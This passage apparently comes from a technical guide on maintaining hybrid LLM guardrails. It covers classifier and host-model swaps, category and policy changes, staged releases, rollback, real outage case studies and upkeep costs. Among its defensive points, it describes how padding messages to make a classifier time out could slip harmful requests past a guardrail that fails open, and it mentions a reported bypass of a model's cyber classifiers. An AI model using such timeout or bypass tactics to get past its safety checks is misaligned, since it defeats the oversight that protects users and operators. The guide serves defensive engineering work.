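Replacing a classifier with a more accurate one can make the guardrail worse, because the rules depend on the exact scores the classifier returns. This failure is specific to hybrid guardrails, where a rule that nobody has edited can give a different answer because the classifier supplying its scores has changed. A new host model, list of harm categories or policy can have similar effects.

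### A new judge under an old rule

In the earlier worked example, a judge scores two predicates at 0.8 and 0.7, and the guardrail blocks the reply because their product, 0.56, is above the threshold of 0.5. Suppose the shop installs a new judge that scores the same reply at 0.8 and 0.6:

0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48

The reply now passes.

The new judge may tell harmful replies from harmless ones as well as the old one but give lower scores. If the shop tests each predicate separately and counts any score above 0.5 as "yes", then 0.7 and 0.6 both count as "yes", and the new judge passes. The error appears only when the shop tests the whole guardrail.

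Such differences have a larger effect on rules with more predicates. If the new judge's scores are all 10% lower, the product of two scores falls by 19% and the product of four by 34%. A rule with two predicates then blocks only cases that would have scored above 0.62 with the old judge, and a rule with four blocks only those above 0.76.

When a new judge gives lower scores, a rule that contains a "not" can become stricter instead of looser. Suppose another rule blocks a request that is harmful and that the customer is not authorised to make. The old judge gives 0.8 for "harmful" and 0.4 for "authorised", so the result is 0.8 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.48, and the request passes. If the new judge gives 0.3 for "authorised", the result rises to 0.56 and the guardrail blocks the request. Lowering the shared threshold would repair the first rule but make the second even stricter.

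Recalibrating the new judge's scores before they reach the rules is safer. The shop runs both judges on the same labelled messages, one predicate at a time. If the new judge is right at 0.6 as often as the old one was at 0.7, the guardrail can treat the new 0.6 as 0.7, which restores the product of 0.56. Without labels, the shop can match scores by rank, giving the new judge's top 5% of messages the scores of the old judge's top 5%. That works only if both judges rank messages in roughly the same order.

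The supplier of a hosted classifier may change it without the shop knowing. The shop should request a fixed version if the supplier offers one, and store the version name with every verdict. It can also send the same few dozen messages every day and compare the scores. If the classifier normally gives identical scores for identical text, the shop can tell from a single different score that something has changed, long before an audit could measure a change in the error rates. If a judge's scores vary from run to run, the shop first needs to run it several times to learn how much variation is normal.

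### The same rules over different classifiers

Kang and Li tested the weighted rules of their guardrail, R²-Guard, with several classifiers. R²-Guard enumerates every combination of true and false for the harm categories and the conclusion "unsafe". It computes each combination's probability from the classifiers' scores and multiplies it by e^*w* for every rule of weight *w* that the combination satisfies. The final score is the share of the total that comes from combinations in which "unsafe" is true.

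A simplified version of their example has one category, self-harm, with a score of 0.45, and an overall "unsafe" score of 0.48. The only rule is that self-harm implies unsafe, with a weight of 5, so the multiplier is about 148.

| Self-harm | Unsafe | Probability from the scores | Satisfies the rule? | Weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.55 × 0.52 = 0.286 | Yes | 42.4 |
| No | Yes | 0.55 × 0.48 = 0.264 | Yes | 39.2 |
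| Yes | No | 0.45 × 0.52 = 0.234 | No | 0.2 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.45 × 0.48 = 0.216 | Yes | 32.1 |

The two unsafe combinations contribute 71.3 to the total of 113.9, so the final score is 0.63 and the guardrail blocks the text. The rule raised the score by ensuring that the third combination, self-harm that is safe, contributes almost nothing to the total.

Some changes in the classifiers don't affect the result under this arrangement. If a new classifier lowers the self-harm score from 0.45 to 0.25, the result is still 0.55. But if it instead lowers the overall "unsafe" score from 0.48 to 0.35, the result falls to 0.49 and the text passes.

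The next table shows how well the full set of rules worked with different classifiers, measured by AUPRC. AUPRC summarises how well a system ranks harmful texts above harmless ones, and a perfect score is 1. The comparison without rules uses each text's highest score in any category.

| Classifiers | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective, a service that scores toxicity | 0.778 | 0.788 |
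| Llama Guard | 0.789 | 0.829 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.870 | 0.907 |
| All three | 0.873 | 0.924 |

The rules raised AUPRC in all seven combinations that Kang and Li tried, by at most 0.071. Replacing OpenAI's service with Perspective under the same rules lowered it by 0.119. The classifiers cover different categories, so part of that drop may come from rules that had no input. AUPRC does not depend on a threshold, so these figures do not show how many individual verdicts a swap would reverse.

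The weights seem to need less upkeep than the classifiers. On one dataset, when every rule had the same weight, AUPRC stayed between 0.922 and 0.931 for weights of 5, 10, 100 and 1,000. It was 0.854 with a weight of zero, which switches the rules off. The weights can also be learned from simulated scores instead of a particular classifier's output, so they should still work if the classifier changes, though Kang and Li did not test this separately.

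### A new host model

Some classifiers read the host model's *embedding* of a text, a list of numbers that represents the text inside the model. This takes less compute than running a second large model, but it makes the classifier depend on one version of the host model.

In the simulation mentioned earlier, Sahoo and colleagues took 10,000 comments from Civil Comments, half of them toxic, and computed embeddings with two Qwen models. They trained a logistic regression on most of these embeddings. This simple classifier multiplies each number in an embedding by a weight and adds up the results. To imitate an update, they altered the embeddings of the 2,000 test comments and left the classifier unchanged.

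The classifier's AUROC fell from 85% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. In 72% of its errors, its confidence was above 80%. According to the paper, noise pushes comments across the boundary between toxic and harmless, but many of them end up about as far from it as before. The classifier's confidence stays high because it depends only on that distance.

According to the paper, it takes a turn of only about 1 degree in the embeddings to cause this collapse. The paper's own formula for random noise gives a much larger angle. It scales each embedding to a length of 1, adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every number, and scales the result back to a length of 1. The embeddings have 896 or 1,024 numbers. With 1,024, the noise has a total length of about

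0.02 × √1,024 = 0.64

Random noise in so many dimensions is almost at right angles to the embedding, so it turns the embedding by about 33 degrees, the angle whose tangent is 0.64. For an embedding of 896 numbers, the angle is about 31 degrees. The noise is also large compared with the individual numbers in the embedding, which have a typical size of 0.03.

The 50% result comes from a noise level of 0.028, which corresponds to a turn of about 40 degrees. Noise below 0.01, a turn of up to about 17 degrees, reduced ROC-AUC by less than 5%. If these results come from the random-noise version of the test, the classifier was fairly robust to small changes and failed only after large ones.

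An angle of about 1 degree does fit another version, in which Sahoo and colleagues moved every embedding by 0.02 in the same direction. But this should shift all the classifier's scores by nearly the same amount, leaving their ranking, and therefore the ROC-AUC, almost unchanged. Yet they report that ROC-AUC fell to between 46% and 52% under the strongest drift of each of the three kinds they simulated, which is hard to reconcile with their formula.

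The paper calls these failures silent, but it did not test any way of detecting them. Average confidence fell from 85% to 73%. Over 2,000 comments, chance would normally move that average by less than one percentage point, so comparing it with the old average would have shown a change, though not that accuracy had collapsed. The paper also concludes that instruction tuning makes a model's embeddings harder to classify. But the tuned model had 4 billion parameters and the untuned one 0.6 billion, so the difference in size could be the cause.

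Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their noise may not resemble a real update and that the result may be specific to logistic regression. They do not know how far embeddings move when a supplier updates a model. The experiment therefore shows that such a classifier can fail while still reporting high confidence, but not that a routine update would make it fail.

The advice to retrain the classifier with every model update is still sound. A host model from a separate training run arranges its embeddings differently and may use embeddings of a different length, so the old classifier weights won't work with it. Retraining need not take much labelling. The shop can run its stored messages through the new model and retrain the classifier on the new embeddings, reusing the old labels as long as the policy hasn't changed. If the classifier judges replies, the shop also needs to label some replies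 from the new model.

Rules can also depend on a model's internals. In *LLMSymGuard*, Aswal and Hudelot (2025) built a guardrail whose predicates refer to numbered features inside Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. They ran 1,500 harmful prompts through the model and trained a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that splits the model's internal activity into many features, few of which are active at once. Of its 8,192 features, 473 were active often enough to use, and 134 of those responded to meaningful words rather than punctuation or stock phrases.

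Each predicate is true if its feature exceeds a threshold, such as 2.5 standard deviations above the feature's average. The best rule blocked a prompt if at least eight features exceeded their thresholds on the same token. It caught 78.8% of harmful prompts and blocked 21.6% of harmless ones. A small version of Llama Guard caught 39.2% of harmful prompts and blocked no harmless ones. The rule's figures are probably too favourable, because Aswal and Hudelot searched for the best settings and don't mention using separate data for that search.

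Switching to a different host model would probably require rebuilding all of this. Feature 512 of one autoencoder is unrelated to feature 512 of another, and the thresholds come from one model's activity. This is an inference, since Aswal and Hudelot tested only one model. Matching old features to new ones by meaning would also be difficult, because all 134 features responded to several categories of harm, and 131 of them to "Illegal and Dangerous Activities". If the new model's internal activity has the same number of dimensions, the old autoencoder will run on it without an error message but give the rules meaningless values.

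### When the list of categories changes

Many classifiers return a category as well as a verdict, and rules often use that category. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) trains and tests image guardrails under five policies, including ones modelled on OpenAI's and Llama Guard's categories. The policies' category lists differ in length and in how finely they divide harm, so a rule written for one list can fail with another, or with a later version of the same list.

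Suppose the shop's classifier returns the code C4 for medical advice, and a rule sends those messages to a pharmacist. In the next version, the supplier inserts defamation as the fourth category, so medical advice becomes C5. The rule now sends complaints about slander to the pharmacist, while questions about doses go to the assistant. Because the rule still fires, a check for rules that have stopped firing would not find the fault.

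| Change to the list | What happens to a rule that names the category |
|---|---|
| Removed | The rule never fires |
| Renumbered | The rule fires on another subject |
| Split in two | The rule covers only the part that keeps the old name |
| Merged with another | The rule also fires on messages it was never meant for |
| Redefined under the same name | The rule gains or loses borderline cases, with no error message |
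| New category added | No rule names it, so the guardrail's default applies |

The shop can limit the damage by using its own category names in the rules and keeping one table that translates the supplier's codes. After an update, someone checks that table instead of every rule. The guardrail should report an error for any code missing from the table. The table can't show that a supplier has redefined a category under the same name, so the shop also needs a few borderline messages to test for each category, with the expected results.

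Rules that link categories to each other need more care. Kang and Li's guardrail has 52 rules, of which 35 link a category to "unsafe" and 17 link categories to each other. Under one of these 17, a text expressing an intention to self-harm is not also a set of instructions for it. If a new list merges those two categories, the rule contradicts itself whenever the merged category applies, and the maintainer has to delete it.

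Kang and Li write in their abstract that the guardrail can adapt to new categories "by simply editing the reasoning graph", the structure that holds the rules. In their experiment, they added hate, sexual content, harassment and violence one after another, without retraining the rest, and reported good results for each category once it was in place. But they also added a classifier trained for each category, which was possible because classifiers for these familiar kinds of harm already existed. For scams with cloned voices, the shop would first have to find or train a classifier, which would take more work than editing the rules.

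### When the policy changes

*PolicyShiftGuard* measures how well image guardrails perform when a new policy reverses the correct verdict. For example, a policy for medical education may allow a picture of a naked body that a policy for families forbids. The benchmark's 28 policies combine seven categories of harm with settings such as journalism and gaming. It applies them to 265 images in 2,000 test cases, and almost every image is allowed in some cases and forbidden in others.

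The *Policy Shift Score* (PSS) uses pairs of cases with the same image but opposite correct answers. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both cases correctly. Random guessing would score about 25, and a model that ignored the policy would score 0. In the table, "familiar" policies come from the same families as those used to train PolicyShiftGuard, and it had not seen the "new" ones.

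| Model | Accuracy, familiar policies | Accuracy, new policies | Average PSS | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 52.0% | 50.7% | 1.6 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.6% | 68.9% | 45.5 | 1.04 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 70.1% | 78.3% | 50.6 | 5.96 |
| PolicyShiftGuard, 7 billion parameters | 86.3% | 69.9% | 72.1 | 0.16 |
| People | 88.0% | 90.0% | not measured | not measured |

Llama Guard 4 scored 1.6, giving nearly the same answer for an image whatever the policy required. PolicyShiftGuard did much better, but its accuracy fell by 16 percentage points on new policies, where Gemini was more accurate without any training on the task. A deployer who writes an unusual policy should expect results closer to those for new policies than to those for policies used in training.

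Part of PolicyShiftGuard's advantage comes from the last stage of its training, in which the model saw each image under one policy that blocks it and another that allows it. The training penalised the model unless its score for "unsafe" was higher under the blocking policy by a set margin. Training on the same kind of examples without this penalty reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's F1 score, which accounts for both missed harm and false alarms, from 72.9 to 59.2, while training with the penalty raised it to 76.9. Adding examples of a new policy to the training data may therefore do little good, or even harm, unless the training also teaches the model to compare policies.

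The team's method of labelling images is useful for upkeep in general. Three models recorded facts about each image, such as whether it shows a real weapon or a medical setting, and a majority vote settled disagreements. Code then applied each policy's rules to these facts to produce the label. When a policy changes, the code can compute new labels without anyone looking at the images again.

The shop could do the same with its messages. A question about knives stored only as "blocked" has a useless label once the shop begins to sell kitchen knives. If the shop instead stores facts such as "mentions a blade", "asks about cooking" and "threatens someone", a short program can relabel the whole collection. A new policy may still depend on a fact that nobody recorded, and errors in the facts carry over to the labels. People who judged a sample of PolicyShiftGuard's test cases disagreed with the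 computed labels 10% to 12% of the time.

The benchmark covers still images and English policies written in a uniform style. It does not test how well the same training would work on conversations or on a long policy written by a company's lawyers.

### Classifiers that read the policy

A deployer can use a model that reads the policy along with every message, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, and change the policy by editing its text instead of retraining a classifier for each policy. *CourtGuard* (2026) gave the model's 20-billion-parameter version a detailed safety policy in one part of the input and the prompt and reply to judge in another part.

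*AdaGuard* (2026) describes models of this kind that judge the behaviour of AI agents. The policy is a numbered or labelled list of rules in ordinary language, and the model returns an analysis followed by the labels of the rules the agent broke. The record of the agent's behaviour goes into a section marked as untrusted, which is meant to keep the model from treating text in the record as policy.

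A label such as "R3" refers only to the third rule in whatever policy the deployer supplied. If the shop inserts a new rule near the top and renumbers the list, code written for the old "R3" will respond to the wrong violation, as with the renumbered categories. Permanent labels such as "refund-limit" avoid this problem.

The PolicyShiftGuard results show that a model can receive a policy and largely ignore it. AdaGuard's 4-billion-parameter model was right in 89.3% of cases on one benchmark and 71.8% on another, so a deployer can't assume that the higher figure will hold for its own policy. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* reports that LlavaGuard, an image guardrail advertised as configurable, was trained and tested under a single policy.

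Letting a model reason before it answers may help, but it takes time. On PolicyShiftGuard's benchmark, reasoning raised the average PSS of Qwen3.5-35B from 18.6 to 29.8 but increased the time per image from 0.12 to 13 seconds. For PolicyShiftGuard's own models, training with written reasoning gave worse results than training on short answers.

A model that reads the policy is a good choice for a deployer whose policy changes often, or as a stopgap while a trained classifier is updated. It doesn't need retraining, but it still needs testing, because every edit to the policy text can affect verdicts on clauses that nobody meant to change. When the shop starts to sell kitchen knives, it therefore needs to test both messages whose verdicts should change and messages whose verdicts should stay the same. "Which knife is best for boning a chicken?" should change from blocked to allowed, while "Which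 knife would scare my neighbour most?" should stay blocked. A model that has merely become more lenient would pass the first test and fail the second. With 60 messages of each kind, the shop can estimate each pass rate to within about 13 percentage points, which is enough to tell whether the new policy affects the model's verdicts at all.

### What to test after each change

A maintainer can quickly find the rules that a change affects if the shop records what each rule depends on. For every predicate, the record should name the model and version that score it, the description the model receives, and the threshold. When the shop replaces a judge, the maintainer can search for its name to find the rules to test. The shop should also run its full labelled set through the whole guardrail after any of the changes in the table, because the judge that returned 0.6 would have passed if each part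 had been tested separately.

| What changes | Tests to rerun | Parts to rebuild or reset |
|---|---|---|
| Judge or classifier | Both versions on the same labelled messages, predicate by predicate, and every rule that uses the scores | Score corrections, thresholds, probes and alarm limits |
| Hosted classifier, changed by its supplier | The same tests, as soon as the daily messages return different scores | The same parts, except probes, which need access to the classifier's internals |
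| Host model | Output checks on fresh replies, tool-call checks, and messages that should trigger each fixed flow | Classifiers and rules that read the old model's internals |
| Category list | Clear and borderline messages for every category, including categories that no rule names | The translation table, and rules that relate categories to each other |
| Policy | Messages whose verdict should change, similar messages whose verdict should not, and boundary tests for the edited clauses | Rules, stored labels, and the classifier or the policy text it reads |
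| Description of a predicate | Every rule that uses the predicate, including rules that negate it | The predicate's threshold or score correction |
| Rule or its priority | The rule's own tests, and tests for every rule it can override | Usually nothing in the models |
| Tool or data field | Planted requests that follow the normal path, and calls built from the current tool description | Names and units in the rules |

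## Releasing an update without causing an outage

An update can pass all of these tests and still fail once live. Every request goes through the guardrail, so a serious fault in it can stop the whole application, even for customers whose requests are harmless.

Frequent updates increase the risk of an outage. Suppose one update in 500 takes the application down. A team that updates its guardrail weekly then has about a 10% chance of an outage in a year, and a team that updates it daily has a 52% chance. But a team that stops updating will miss more and more harm as attackers adapt.

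CrowdStrike and Cloudflare, two large security companies, used to release ordinary software in stages but send out new detection rules and settings everywhere at once to respond quickly to attacks. Three of these changes caused major outages in 2024 and 2025. The products involved are security filters that combine written rules with learned models. Like guardrails for language models, they check everything that passes through them and need constant updates.

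### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon is a security program that runs deep inside the Windows operating system. On 19 July 2024, at 04:09 UTC, the company sent customers' computers two new rules for detecting misuse of the channels that Windows programs use to exchange data. Computers that received the rules began to crash.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to a mismatch between the 21 input fields defined for this type of rule and the 20 values Falcon supplied. One of the new rules tested the 21st field, so Falcon tried to read past the end of the list of values, and Windows crashed.

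The mismatch had existed since February. It caused no trouble in a stress test or four earlier releases because the rules used in them had a wildcard in the 21st field, which matches anything, so Falcon never had to read the missing value. The program that validated new rules assumed there would be 21 inputs, so it approved the faulty rule. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) lists the stress test and the earlier releases among the reasons the company trusted the new rules, although neither had tested the part that failed.

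CrowdStrike withdrew the rules at 05:27, after 78 minutes. By then they had affected about 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total, according to a Microsoft estimate in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. The withdrawal protected computers that came online later but did not repair those that had already crashed. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that the number of Falcon-equipped Windows computers online was more than 97% of its pre-outage level on 24 July and about 99% on 29 July.

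CrowdStrike now checks the number of fields when it builds Falcon, and a missing value no longer causes a crash. It also tests every field with something other than a wildcard. It sends new rules to a small group of computers first and then to larger groups, with time for monitoring in between. Customers can choose when and where to receive them.

### Cloudflare, November 2025

Cloudflare, which carries traffic between websites and their visitors, uses a system that closely resembles a hybrid guardrail. A machine-learning model gives each request a score indicating whether a person or a program sent it, and website owners write rules that use the score.

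The model needs a file that lists its *features*, the traits it uses to make a prediction. Cloudflare's software rebuilt this file every five minutes and sent it to the whole network. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) reports that engineers changed the permissions on a database at 11:05 UTC that day. The query that built the file did not specify which database to use, so it began to return duplicate features. The file normally held about 60 features, and the software crashed instead of rejecting a file with more than 200. Prince writes that the file doubled in size, though 60 features would have to more than triple to exceed 200.

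At first, only some parts of the database produced bad files, so the network kept recovering and failing again, and the team suspected an attack. Most of Cloudflare's core traffic stopped. Engineers restored an older file, which ended the main outage at 14:30, and all services were back to normal by 17:06. By this timeline the main outage lasted about three hours, but Cloudflare's plan for preventing further outages, *Code Orange* (2025), gives about two hours and ten minutes.

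Servers with an older version of the software did not crash but gave every request a score of zero, so websites with rules against bots would have blocked many ordinary visitors. In the shop's guardrail, where a low score means "harmless", the same fault would let everything through without an error message. A missing score should therefore produce an error instead of a number, and the rules should handle that error separately.

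After the outage, Cloudflare set out to check its own configuration files as strictly as files from customers, and to add more switches for turning off features quickly.

### Cloudflare, December 2025

A switch of this kind set off the next outage, 17 days later. Cloudflare was trying to protect websites from a newly disclosed vulnerability in React, a widely used web framework. Its firewall needed to examine larger requests, so engineers began gradually releasing a change that raised the limit from 128 KB to 1 MB. But an internal tool for testing new firewall rules did not support the larger size, so they turned the tool off with a killswitch, a control that disables a rule on every server within seconds.

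Nobody had ever used the killswitch on a rule that runs another set of rules. The software skipped the rule correctly but then looked for its results, found none and returned an error code to the visitor. Cloudflare (2025) describes this as a simple mistake that had gone unnoticed in the code for years. Testing the killswitch once on a test server with the same configuration would probably have revealed the mistake.

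The change went out at 08:47 UTC and reached the whole network by 08:48. Automated alerts followed at 08:50, and engineers ended the outage at 09:12 by reversing the change. The affected customers accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's HTTP traffic. Cloudflare had decided after the November outage to release configuration changes gradually, but had not finished the work.

Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) still defends killswitches, because complex systems eventually behave unexpectedly and engineers need ways to change them while they run. That seems right, but a killswitch needs testing on every type of rule it might disable.

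Cloudflare (2026) reports that by May 2026 it was releasing most internal configuration changes in stages, with software that monitors each stage and reverses the change if something goes wrong. But in another post-mortem, Cloudflare (2026) traces an outage on 20 February to a change that was part of this safety work.

### An urgent classifier update at Anthropic

An urgent update can also do harm without an outage, as happened with the guardrail around Claude Fable 5, a language model from Anthropic. The guardrail uses classifiers to check requests for dangerous uses in cybersecurity. Shortly after the model's release on 9 June 2026, researchers at Amazon reported a way past them. The US government then imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users because it could not verify their nationality. The suspension therefore resulted from the export controls, not from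 a faulty update.

Anthropic trained a new classifier within about two weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. The post gives no figure for the increase, so outsiders can't judge the trade-off. According to Fortune (2026), a company spokesperson had already warned that another set of Fable 5's classifiers, which cover the development of advanced language models, might raise more false alarms while Anthropic adapted them to new threats.

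By contrast, Anthropic reports that its classifiers flagged fewer requests after later updates. When a classifier flags a request, Fable 5 hands it to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer of these handovers for biology in the company's own tests. For cybersecurity, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* claims 60% fewer false positives with the next version. Part of that reduction comes from a looser policy that lets users search for software vulnerabilities, so the figure does not measure how much the classifiers themselves improved.

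### Running the new version in shadow

In *shadow running*, the new version checks live requests alongside the old one, but only the old version's verdicts take effect. Staff then read the requests on which the two disagree. Cloudflare similarly tests new firewall rules by logging what they would do before offering them to customers.

Shadow running is good at finding harm that the old version caught and the new one misses. Suppose a service handles a million requests, of which 5,000 are harmful, and the update would raise the share of harmful requests missed from 0.2% to 1%. The old version misses 10 harmful requests and the new one misses 50, so the old version blocked at least 40 that the new one passed. Staff can find them by reading only the requests on which the two versions disagreed in that way. The shop gets 1,000 messages a day, so it would need almost three years to collect as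 much traffic.

Shadow running can't reveal harm that both versions miss, or how people react to the new verdicts, such as whether a blocked customer rewords the request or gives up. The new version also has to run separately from the live system, so that a crash or delay in it can't affect customers.

### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, the new version makes real decisions for a small share of traffic, and the share grows if nothing goes wrong. Cloudflare's software updates go to its own employees first, then to growing numbers of customers, starting with those who don't pay. Before a release, the team responsible defines what counts as success or failure, how fast to proceed and what to do if a stage fails.

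The shop should assign each customer to one version instead of choosing a version for every message. Otherwise, if the new version blocks a request, the customer could send it again and reach the old version.

Urgent fixes can go through the same stages more quickly. In Cloudflare's December outage, the alerts came three minutes after the change, when it was already everywhere. A first stage of ten minutes on 1% of servers would probably have contained the fault, and would have only briefly delayed turning off a testing tool. Ten minutes may matter more during an attack, but a short stage can still catch an update that crashes or that blocks nearly everyone.

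### What 10,000 requests can show

Smaller faults take longer to appear, and some never do. Suppose the new version handles 10,000 requests in its first stage, 50 of them harmful, and that it blocks more harmless requests and lets through more harmful ones than the old version did. The last row of the table adds 1,000 harmful requests that the shop planted.

| | Old error rate | New error rate | Errors expected at the old rate | Errors expected at the new rate |
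|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests blocked, of 9,950 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 10 | 30 |
| Harmful requests missed, of 50 | 0.2% | 1% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Planted harmful requests missed, of 1,000 | 0.2% | 1% | 2 | 10 |

The rise in over-blocking is easy to detect. If the shop stops the release at 20 wrongly blocked requests, it will catch the faulty update about 98% of the time and stop an update that is no worse than the old version about 0.3% of the time. Someone has to read all the blocked requests to count the wrong ones, but there are only 60 to 80.

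The rise in missed harm does not show up in live traffic, even though the rate is five times as high. There is a 61% chance that the faulty update misses none of the 50 harmful requests, compared with 90% at the old rate. If it does miss one, that request is one of more than 9,900 that passed. A shop that watches only its live traffic will notice an update that is too strict but not one that is too lenient.

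Planted harmful tests correct this imbalance. If the shop plants 1,000 of them and stops the release at six misses, it will catch the faulty update about 93% of the time and wrongly stop a good one about 2% of the time. Fifty tests would be no better than the live traffic.

The calculation assumes the planted requests are as varied and hard to recognise as real ones, and that the classifier did not train on them. The shop can run most of the tests before release, but it should send some through the live system, as with the planted tests for rules.

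### Rolling back

*Rollback* means returning to the last version that worked. In a hybrid guardrail, that version includes the rules, classifier, score corrections, thresholds and policy text, because each depends on the others. If the shop restores the old classifier but keeps the new thresholds, it will be running a combination nobody has tested. Storing all the parts as one package and restoring them together is safer.

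Rolling back an update stops further damage but does not undo earlier damage. The shop may have to recover refunds that should have needed approval, or remove customers from a blocklist. If the update closed a gap that attackers were using, rolling back reopens it, so the shop may need a temporary rule while staff decide whether to recalibrate or retrain.

The tools for rolling back an update must work even when the guardrail has failed. During Cloudflare's outages, the company's own security systems blocked staff from using tools they needed. Cloudflare has since created backup access for 18 key services, and more than 200 employees took part in an exercise on 7 April 2026. The shop can use something much simpler, such as a restore command that does not pass through the guardrail and that two people have practised.

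### Blocking or passing when the guardrail fails

If the guardrail crashes or takes too long to answer, the application must either let the request through, which is called *failing open*, or block it, which is called *failing closed*. Cloudflare first tries to use the last configuration that worked, which it calls *failing stale*. If there is none, whether the system fails open or closed depends on the product. Cloudflare's bot detection fails open because the company considers some unwanted bots better than an unreachable website.

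For software agents that can take sensitive cybersecurity actions, OpenAI recommends failing closed, which means blocking an action if nothing can review it. This is reasonable because a single wrong action could do serious damage.

One compromise is to send requests to a less capable model. Anthropic does this with requests that its classifiers flag, and OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes the same approach for suspicious traffic. A deployer could also do this when the classifier fails, provided the weaker model can't do much harm without the classifier's checks.

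An hour's failure affects about 42 of the shop's messages, of which fewer than one is likely to be harmful. But failing open on conversation gives attackers a reason to cause failures. If very long messages make the classifier time out, anyone who discovers this can get a harmful request through by padding it with text. The shop should therefore block any message that itself causes an error, even if it lets messages through during a general outage.

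| What fails | What the shop does | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A new version of any part | Restores the previous package | The old version is out of date but tested |
| The refund rule | Holds all refunds for a person | A delay is easier to correct than a wrong payment |
| The harm classifier, with no working version left | Limits the assistant to fixed replies about orders and deliveries | Customers still get some help, and the model writes nothing unchecked |
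| The classifier for tone | Passes replies and records that nobody checked them | A rude reply does little damage |
| Any check, on one message only | Blocks that message | The sender may have caused the error on purpose |

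## Estimating what upkeep costs

Audits, rule reviews, tests and staged releases all take staff time, and a guardrail adds computation and delay to every message. A deployer can estimate the yearly cost in advance, but many of the numbers have to come from its own records.

### Why upkeep can cost more than building

In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google drew on their experience with live systems to argue that machine-learning systems are fairly quick and cheap to build but difficult and expensive to maintain. Software engineers use *technical debt* to mean the extra work later that results from working fast now.

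Several of their examples apply directly to hybrid guardrails. Staff who set thresholds by hand may have to reset them after every model update. Learning code may make up 5% or less of a mature system, while most of the rest moves data in and out of that code. The team also warns against *correction cascades*, in which a small model corrects the output of a larger one. Sandoval and Topcu's probes fit this description, since every later change to the classifier requires new probes.

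Sculley and colleagues give no cost data and acknowledge that technical debt has no strict measure. Their paper is a good reason to budget for upkeep, but it doesn't show how much to budget.

### A formula for the yearly cost

yearly cost = hourly wage × staff hours + computation + lost business + incident losses

The staff hours are the sum of the first five rows in this table.

| Term | How to calculate it | What makes it grow |
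|---|---|---|
| Labelling | (Drift episodes × labels per episode + false alarms × labels per false alarm + labels for scheduled audits) × time per label × (1 + share labelled twice) | Drift, and traffic through false alarms |
| Rules | Rules × reviews a year × time per review + policy and tool changes × time per change | Number of rules, rate of policy change |
| Updates | Retrainings × time per retraining + releases × testing time per release | Drift, rate of policy change |
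| Appeals | Harmless messages × over-blocking rate × share of customers who appeal × time per appeal | Traffic |
| Incident response | Incidents × time per incident | Number of faulty updates and missed attacks |
| Computation | Messages × checks per message × price per check | Traffic |
| Lost business | Customers who leave because of a wrong block or a delay × profit lost per customer | Traffic |
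| Incident losses | Incidents × average damage | Traffic, and what the assistant is able to do |

The time spent maintaining rules can grow faster than the number of rules if people, instead of a solver, look for conflicts between them. Forty rules form 780 pairs to compare, and 80 rules form 3,160.

### A worked budget

Suppose the imaginary shop, which receives 1,000 messages a day, has 12 drift episodes a year, each needing 870 labels, the mean in Sandoval and Topcu's simulation. That makes 10,440 labels, or 348 hours at two minutes each. The median of 600 would be wrong for a yearly budget because it leaves out the extra labels needed for the most difficult episodes.

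In the same simulation, the alarm sounded falsely about once per 120,000 items, which would mean three false alarms a year for the shop.

| Item | Calculation | Hours | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift repairs | 12 × 870 labels × 2 minutes | 348 | Labels from the simulation, the rest assumed |
| False alarms | 3 × 300 labels × 2 minutes | 30 | Rate from the simulation, the rest assumed |
| Monthly audits | 12 × 300 labels × 2 minutes | 120 | Assumed |
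| Second reviewer for one label in five | 2,988 labels × 2 minutes | 100 | Assumed |
| Rule reviews | 40 rules × 2 reviews × 1 hour | 80 | Assumed |
| Policy and tool changes | 12 × 8 hours | 96 | Assumed |
| Retraining | 2.5 × 40 hours | 100 | 21% of repairs fail in the simulation, the rest assumed |
| Testing and release | 24 updates × 4 hours | 96 | Assumed |
| Appeals | 1,789 × 5 minutes | 149 | The shop's 5% over-blocking rate, with one blocked customer in ten appealing |
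| Incident response | 2 × 20 hours | 40 | Assumed |
| **Total** | | **1,159** | |

This is about two thirds of a full-time job. At $50 an hour, it costs about $58,000 a year.

Computation adds little to the cost. OpenRouter's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety* lists a hosted version of an open NVIDIA safety classifier at $0.20 per million tokens. At two checks per message and 1,000 tokens per check, the shop pays $146 a year. If one wrong block in a hundred loses an order worth $20 in profit, the shop also loses about $3,600, which brings the total to about $62,000.

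The budget leaves out incident losses because an average is a poor guide to rare disasters. Sculley and colleagues give the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete code behaved unexpectedly.

### Which assumption matters most

Each row of the next table changes one assumption and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Total hours |
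|---|---|
| No change | 1,159 |
| 6,800 labels per drift episode instead of 870 | 4,005 |
| 5 minutes per label instead of 2 | 2,055 |
| 24 drift episodes instead of 12 | 1,724 |
| A policy or tool change every week instead of every month | 1,639 |
| A second reviewer for every label | 1,557 |
| 16 false alarms instead of 3 | 1,315 |
| 80 rules instead of 40 | 1,239 |
| 1% over-blocking instead of 5% | 1,039 |

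The estimate depends most on the number of labels per episode. The published mean is probably too low for ordinary traffic, where harm is rarer than in the simulation. About 16% of the items in one of the simulation's test sets were harmful, compared with 2% of the shop's messages, so a random sample would need almost eight times as many labels, about 6,800 per episode. Staff would then read more than a fifth of the shop's messages.

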